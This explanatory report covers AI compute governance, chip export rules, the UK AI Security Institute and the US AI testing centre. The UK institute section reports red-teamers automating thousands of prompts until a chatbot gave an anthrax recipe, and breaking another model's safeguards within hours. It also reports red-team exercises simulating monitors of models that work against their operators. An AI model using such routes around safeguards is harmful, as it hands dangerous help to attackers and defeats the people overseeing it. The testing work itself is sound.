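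Since May 2025, Congress has considered requiring location checks on chips. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act include Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the bill would give the government 180 days after enactment to require location checks on chips before export. Researchers have given longer estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that location checks based on signal delay are two to four years away, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough.

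The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It had still not become law in mid-November, when t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026) reported new interest in it after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which takes a different approach that needs no new technology, has gone further and passed the Senate in May. It would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

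### The case against compute thresholds

Many critics of compute thresholds know the technology well. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Algorithmic progress is the most common objection. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of between 3 and 60 times fewer each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. At the high end, it would take less than 10²², a thousandth of the EU's threshold. If this goes on for long enough, people could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

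Sastry and colleagues reply that developers at the frontier use the same improvements to build better models, and still need enormous amounts of computing power to do it. A threshold can therefore still identify the most capable current models. This is a good answer if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, Sastry and colleagues accept that the threshold only delays the spread of that ability, and hope that society would use the time to prepare.

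Specialised models are a related problem because they can take relatively little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A model can also gain ability from extra computing at the time of use, which doesn't add to the training count. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts and a program can check its answers, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that models below the EU's threshold can perform at frontier level this way. Regulators could watch for heavy use as well as heavy training, since running a model at scale also takes a data centre. But *Beyond Training* warns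 that improved algorithms would weaken this check too.

Distillation lets a developer train a small model on a large one's answers. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, less than 0.5% of the EU's threshold. Including the operations a 400-billion-parameter model needs to write those tokens, the total is still under a tenth of the threshold. A rule can still cover the large model and require its developer to protect it, but not if its weights are already public.

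Heim and Koessler's general reply is that a threshold should be a first filter. Exceeding it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should decide what else the developer must do. Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar case in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), arguing that lawmakers use training compute mainly because it can easily, if imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

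I find this convincing for models that pass the threshold without being dangerous, since testing can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody will test them. Heim and Koessler recommend updating thresholds and adding other measures, but whether to raise or lower the thresholds is debatable. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, but falling costs are a reason to raise them, since more small developers would otherwise have to comply.

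Lawmakers have kept using thresholds anyway. The EU still uses 10²⁵. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, and the FRONTIER Act would too if Congress passed it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power in other countries' data centres. BIS released the newest American rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict this, and it took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

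Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This is the same kind of score that brought the A800 under control. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure. At 30% of full speed, 750 H100s would take almost eleven months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. The limit applies to both training and running a model, so it partly answers the objection about computing at the time of use.

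National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Egan and Heim proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies in 2023, and Biden's order had included one too. Other researchers had also suggested it, so Egan and Heim's paper may have been one influence among several.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The cancellation removes an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, which are much easier to copy and send abroad than chips.

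BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. An engineer might start with the phrase "linked data centers". The limit applies to the total number of chips across data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so a customer could try renting 700 chips in each of several centres and keeping their work separate. Whether this helps depends on how well a developer can split a training run between sites that communicate little, which researchers are still working out. Commenters may also need to reach people outside BIS, because BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule.

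### Who kept working together

Several members of this group have continued to write together. Heim and Leonie Koessler published their paper on thresholds three months after the 2024 paper. In 2025 Heim and Brundage joined Mauricio Baker, who had commented on both Shavit's paper and the 2024 one, and two others on a RAND report about verifying international AI agreements, which *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites. The collaboration has lasted even though Heim had moved to RAND and Brundage had left OpenAI.

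Some people went into government. Khan, who had mapped the chip supply chain, worked on technology at the White House National Security Council and then at the Commerce Department under President Biden. Outsiders can't easily tell how much he shaped particular rules. Jade Leung, who commented on both Shavit's paper and the 2024 one, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Most of the 2024 paper's authors seem to have stayed in universities, think tanks and companies.

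Think tanks have given the work some continuity. In 2024, IAPS published Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's report on location checks. Grunewald, who was writing about chip smuggling by 2023, still works on it at IAPS. His 2026 co-author, Bruna Avellar, did part of the research as an IAPS fellow.

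## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Claude Mythos Preview, employs technical researchers and policy practitioners side by side. A few of them have worked there since 2023, longer than a fellowship would have allowed.

### How a department hired machine learning researchers

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of progress was "surprising even to them". The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI that summer. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, and it became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

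The taskforce recruited well-known people first and most of its researchers later. In its first 11 weeks it signed up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, hired professors from Cambridge and Oxford, and announced four research partnerships, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its own posts.

| Date | Progress in hiring |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Advisory board in place, first professors hired |
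| October 2023 | Research team triples in capacity, with leaders from OpenAI among the recruits |
| February 2024 | 23 more researchers since October, and leaders from DeepMind and Oxford |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers |
| Mid-2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

Recruiting the professors first was probably wise, because young researchers had little reason to want a job in a ministry but could see which scientists they would work with.

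Pay was harder to fix. Job advertisements for technical posts now divide the salary into a base and a "technical talent allowance", according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it on anything. The New York Times reports that people below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join.

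The institute contributes 28.97% of a researcher's base salary to their pension, excluding the allowance. If £75,000 of a £145,000 package were base salary (an invented split), the contribution would be about £21,700, compared with about £42,000 if the whole package counted.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship. But some posts need security vetting. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest at least ten. A researcher who has recently arrived in Britain might therefore design a test but be unable to read the intelligence agencies' assessment of the result.

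The institute has also relaxed the civil service interview. Technical applicants take coding tests or technical interviews, and no applicant has to answer in the rigid formats that government recruiters often use. A capable machine learning researcher could easily fail an interview like that.

### Staff, money and leaders in late 2026

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees, probably counting only technical staff. The institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes the institute's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years.

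The institute receives £66 million a year. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at that rate. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 Budget added £120 million.

Its leaders have come from AI companies, universities, the civil service and the intelligence agency GCHQ, and most of them changed jobs in 2025 or 2026.

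| Person | Came from | Main post at the institute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investing | Chair | Chair |
| Henry de Zoete | Advising ministers, and a start-up | Director | Director |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Deputy director of the research unit | Chief strategy officer |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair, and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce |
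| Oliver Ilott | Civil service | Founding director | Head of the AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Interim director | GCHQ |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and DeepMind | Chief scientist | Starting a non-profit research organisation |

De Zoete took over from Beaumont in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). So the institute lost its chief scientist and its chief technology officer within a few months, and the two people now running it have policy backgrounds.

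The institute also changed departments. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the institute had sat, and moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. That puts it closer to the prime minister. (At the end of November, its website still gave the abolished department as its home.)

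### From a question about hacking to the prime minister

The test of Mythos Preview began with a question about how much AI can help someone attack a computer network. Cyber misuse is one of the institute's seven listed research areas, which also include alignment and the use of AI to influence people. Burnikell, a career civil servant who had worked on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees, was probably in charge of research strategy. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he set the strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams until he became chief strategy officer in August.

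Technical staff design the tests, and their method depends on how far a danger has developed. Irving explains this in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave. If companies already have defences, such as safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon, the institute tries to break them. Xander Davies, who leads a team that does this, let a reporter watch in May 2026. A chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave a recipe.

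Researchers may have no defences to test when a danger has barely appeared. When the institute began studying models that work against their own operators, no developer had safeguards against them. The institute's researchers therefore split into two sides. One side simulated the defences and the other attacked them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. The company network that Mythos Preview attacked was also simulated, but in that test the researchers were measuring the model's ability to attack, not the strength of the defences.

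The institute then needs access to the model, and no law requires a company to provide it before release. Politicians obtained a general promise of access at the 2023 summit. The institute has since made more detailed arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing.

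The institute tells companies about problems directly. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies said. It shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, but it published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is very fast for a government publication.

Leung was a more direct source for ministers than the published results. From August 2025 until September 2026, she divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's adviser on AI. She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). In effect, Leung, who came from an AI company, briefed the prime minister while a civil servant directed the researchers.

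Irving writes that officials in Britain and elsewhere widely took up the Mythos findings, but he doesn't name a decision that the findings changed. He says much of the influence happens out of sight, which is plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it.

### The letter of November 2026

The last step, from advice to decision, is easier to see in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent on 29 November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

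Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. One of them, Liam Byrne, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves good purposes. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

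The scientists' letter probably set down in four pages what the institute had already been telling Burnham, in a form he could read aloud and publish. It came in on Sunday and the new policy came out on Monday, which looks like instrumental use, but the letter can hardly have produced the policy overnight. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and he told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He also credited his conversations with the heads of AI companies, so both the institute and the firms whose models it tests helped to shape the decision.

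Burnham and two news reports mostly kept the doubt expressed in the letter. Burnham read out the words "highly uncertain", and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quoted them. An Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, weakened them to "though is not certain". They probably kept the doubt because it was in the same sentence as the warning.

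Reuters attributed to the institute the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript, these words are Burnham's own comment after he finishes quoting. Even when an adviser writes carefully, the press can attribute a politician's summary to them.

### Irving's two accounts

Irving had worked on AI for ten years and led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024. That October, he gave two reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. First, AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and have time to act. Second, very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so one more would make a larger difference there than in a company. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the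 institute was the better choice.

When he was deciding, he asked what he would do there if other people already had evaluations covered. Somebody asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He ended up spending most of his time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for models of different abilities.

In his second account, he corrects the first. He had assumed that joining the government meant largely giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought only companies had the access and computing power for the best work. He writes that this was "a bad take." Some research does need a company's resources, but he came to think that company safety teams choose from a narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try the others.

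His technical advice also broadened as more teams wanted it. At first, about 80% of it was on safety cases and 20% was on everything else, from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end, about 20% was on a narrow subject (alignment) and 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams.

Irving says friction with the rest of government has fallen in many ways. He thinks this is because a team that uses its freedom to get results tends to be given more. This fits the institute's history, but over the same period he became more senior, Leung went to work in Downing Street, and AI became a much larger political subject. Any of these changes could also have made officials more likely to say yes.

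Both memoirs are also job advertisements, since each ends by inviting readers to apply. Irving's admission that he had misjudged the work makes his account more believable.

### Where each side corrects the other

The clearest correction came in Irving's first few days, when British officials asked him to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024. He then travelled to Seoul with the British delegation. De Zoete was one of Britain's two lead negotiators there, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. A researcher can tell negotiators which of the words acceptable to the other parties describe something a company can actually do.

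Examples of officials correcting researchers are harder to find. Irving enjoyed meetings where machine learning experts, lawyers, civil servants and policy specialists worked out how the government should deal with AI, but he doesn't describe an official catching a researcher's mistake. Officials might object to research that doesn't affect decisions. On its careers page, the institute asks for people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't", whereas a university researcher can continue such work if it interests other researchers.

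The civil servants have published much less about the work than the researchers have. Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, said in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that government had to "resist false certainty" about AI and build up evidence. This is close to how a scientist would put it, perhaps because years of intelligence work teach the same caution as research. The policymaker in the National Research Council's account, by contrast, prefers plain assertions.

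Brigit Goebelbecker was the institute's strategy principal for two years and worked between its policy, research and operations teams. Her job was to develop the institute's priorities and make sure that its structure could deliver them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hired her as chief executive, says the institute has to move at the pace of a start-up "while carrying the accountabilities of government". An organisation of several hundred people needs staff in roles like hers, though a team of 30 can probably settle its priorities informally.

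In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. The institute offered a date in September, but it fell in the recess for party conferences, when the MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, told de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. De Zoete had been in the job for about a month, and the government had just moved the institute to a new department, but anyone who had worked in Westminster should have known when the recess was.

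Davies, a junior researcher, was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him. He had come to London from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and his team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. His quoted remarks are about companies, not ministers: "They actually strengthen their system with us." A researcher in his position may find it much easier to see the work's effect on a product than its effect on a policy.

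### Access by permission

Critics have complained from the start that companies give the institute access only voluntarily. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and wanted the government to name any company that had refused. Access has improved, as the Mythos test shows, but it still depends on companies' goodwill. The institute also gets less information than an inspector would. The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

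When members of both Houses asked in 2025 about giving the institute statutory or binding powers, the ministers Feryal Clark (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) and Baroness Lloyd (Parallel Parliament) replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it doesn't help with a model that a company has not released, because nobody is using it yet and no regulator is responsible for it.

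A better defence is that companies may be more open with a partner than with a regulator. If the institute could fine companies over its findings, lawyers would probably attend every meeting and Davies would hear less about how a company fixed problems. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could avoid some of the difficulty by giving another body the power to demand access and leaving the testing to the institute.

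Depending on companies for access to their next models could also make the institute reluctant to criticise them. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or DeepMind. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion. The sale removed a financial conflict of interest, but the institute still depends on the companies. However, it has said publicly that it found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested, so it can't be avoiding criticism altogether.

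Burnham's principles would allow independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside the companies. For now he is asking the companies to cooperate. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety work, and asked whether the companies would accept such checks. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

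### The change of name

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reproduces the announcement, in which he called the changes "the logical next step".

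The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) saw the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI, which carry their own risks. Other critics objected to the work the institute might drop. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected complaints that "security" covers much less than "safety", including a joke in The Register about being free to enjoy biased and racist AI.

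They were partly right. The institute's research areas in 2026 do not include bias or discrimination, but they do include alignment, the control of AI systems and the effect of AI on people's opinions. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 projects on alignment. Fears that it would stop studying loss of control and work only on crime and espionage have not come true so far.

### Why people leave

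Among the institute's best-known departures, Irving is starting a non-profit, Goebelbecker joined a foundation, Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Leung stayed on part-time while taking a visiting post at Stanford. None of them went to an AI company, although the pay gap gives staff a reason to, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which implies returning to where they came from. But these are senior people who could afford to choose and whose moves made the news. A junior engineer who left for a company would probably attract no attention, so only the institute could say how common such moves are.

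Reorganisation is another reason officials leave. When Burnham abolished the department, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave if governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. An official who leaves takes knowledge that a new machine learning researcher can't replace, such as who to ring in the Treasury.

### What has lasted

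The institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and anyone can still use it. That November it added dozens of ready-made tests. Another government or a university can repeat the institute's methods without hiring its staff, so the tools are the part of its work most likely to survive a reorganisation.

The institute has also repeated its evaluations for long enough to show trends. In December 2025 it published a report that drew on two years of testing. More recently, it found that the hacking abilities of models with public weights were 4 to 7 months behind those of the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A minister deciding how long Britain has to prepare for a new kind of attack needs this sort of figure, which a one-year fellow could not have produced.

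People who worked at the institute now hold posts elsewhere in government. Ilott went from founding director to director general for AI, and has led the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government since August 2026, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Leung advises the same taskforce. Movement from research into policy seems rarer than movement between policy posts, since Ilott, Burnikell and de Zoete all worked in policy before they joined the institute. All three spent years working with researchers, though, and Burnikell managed researchers.

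The institute has outlasted two prime ministers, a change of governing party and the department that housed it, so by any reasonable test the collaboration has lasted. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, praised the Conservative Sunak for founding it. It is still fragile, because a prime minister who can move it to another department on his first day could presumably close it almost as easily. Other countries, including Australia, have copied it. Australia's new institute agreed in May 2026 to exchange staff with the British one, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

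## The US government's AI testing centre

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier AI models. It has had three names since 2023, and in 2026 it lost two directors within three months. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

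### Three names

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office.

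That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the renamed centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the centre's tasks as helping companies develop voluntary standards, making agreements with developers, testing for national security risks and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Kelly's institute had already made such agreements and run tests, so the stated purpose probably changed more than the daily work did.

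In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). As a result, the centre got its third name, and by 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, so the new name doesn't mean the centre tests anything different.

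### Inside a standards agency

Under all three names, the centre has belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. NIST can issue guidance but can't make anyone follow it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, explains how guidance that organisations adopt voluntarily can later be required by contracts or regulations. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, for example, is now a condition of defence contracts.

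The centre has no legal powers, so it depends on other people trusting its measurements. It needs machine learning researchers to find out what a model can do and measurement scientists to work out how far to trust the score. It also needs policy staff to negotiate access with companies and deal with the defence, energy and intelligence officials who may use the results.

NIST also has a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advise on measurement. NIST relaunched the group in May 2026 with six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation and chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it was hard to tell what the consortium had done since 2024, because NIST had not published records of its meetings or achievements.

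### What the technical staff do

In 2026, NIST advertised for a "member of technical staff" on the centre's Frontier Assessment team. The person would design and run evaluations of American and foreign models, build the evaluation software, track AI's progress and spread, and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They would also write briefings and explain findings to government officials.

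New ways of testing are needed partly because AI agents are hard to judge by results alone. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

The notice uses old civil service categories for this modern job. Applicants must show "customer service" as well as technical skill, and can't use a degree to qualify, though experience of AI research counts. NIST doesn't have to rank applicants, because a "severe shortage of candidates" gives it authority to hire directly. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, at the end of which they lose the job unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". That might worry a researcher giving up a company salary, especially after what happened to the centre's directors.

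The centre's joint work with the British institute includes *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. They tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University about attacking flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser, and on the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview faced.

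| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The assessment also puts models that took different tests on one scale, so an official can see at a glance how far apart two models are. Its method draws on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. Each 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has even odds on a task (50%), a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 (91%). The chart shows more uncertainty about Kimi K3 than about the others because its score comes from ExploitBench alone.

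The table could still mislead readers, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Three weeks later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) didn't mention that Kimi K3 had performed far below the best models. That looks like tactical use, since the finding he quoted supported his argument that the centre urgently needed a director.

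The centre's tests may have had a more direct effect in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested both the company's old and new safeguards. The department lifted the controls after two or three weeks (reports differ), and Lutnick said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. If the tests helped to persuade him, this is instrumental use, but the account of the testing comes from Anthropic, which wanted the controls removed.

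### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. He left after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a gentler version. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that the department selected somebody else while Burns was still onboarding, and quoted no reason beyond a wish to go in another direction. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision. Neither explains why his time at Anthropic, which must have been on his résumé, became a problem only after he had the job.

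The reported objection seems to have had more to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than with conflicts of interest. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. The centre also tests OpenAI's models, but none of these reports mentions an objection to Burns's time at OpenAI.

His replacement, Chris Fall, trained as a neuroscientist and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", though the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, simply called him the next director. Khanna's letter, citing press reports, says the White House ousted him,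 but the department has given no reason for his departure.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier and now had both jobs. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it hadn't by 8 November.

### How far the halt to publishing went

In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of a larger change in June, when officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's executive order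 of 2 June.

That order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Secrecy is reasonable here because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the centre had also published less dangerous findings, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator, called for it to resume publishing where possible. In his letter, he points out that businesses could use the centre's research to avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

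The Kimi K3 assessment came out more than six weeks after the order, so the halt can't have been complete at first. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped the reports in June, but Khanna's complaint in August was narrower, about missing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Perhaps officials made an exception for reports on the security of Chinese models. By November, the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped altogether.

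Delays had happened before 2026. The former official writing in Just Security saw the centre test the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do, so faster testing alone would not have helped anyone outside the department.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal.

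In November, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts could be true if the formal move had not happened yet. Both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decisions. The argument has some merit, since the centre was missing from a White House programme on AI and cybersecurity in July, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, and test results are of little use to officials who never see them. Supporters also hope the move will bring more money.

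Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that decisions that matter so much to the public "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Britain's institute also moved closer to the prime minister in 2026, but it kept publishing its findings, so outsiders could still compare them with what ministers said. Unless the American centre publishes its findings, nobody outside the government can tell whether the critics are right.

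### Hiring from the companies under test

Burns's appointment would have raised a difficult question about conflicts of interest even without the quarrel over Anthropic, because the people who know frontier models best have usually worked for the companies whose models the centre tests.

A former employee of one of these companies may own shares, have friends on the team whose model is under test, or hope to return. OpenAI might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to someone who has just left Anthropic, and the centre has no legal power to demand access. A ban on hiring such people would be simple to apply and easy for the public to understand, but it would exclude many of the most capable testers from an agency that already reports a severe shortage. It also would not cover an academic who has never worked for an AI company but would like to.

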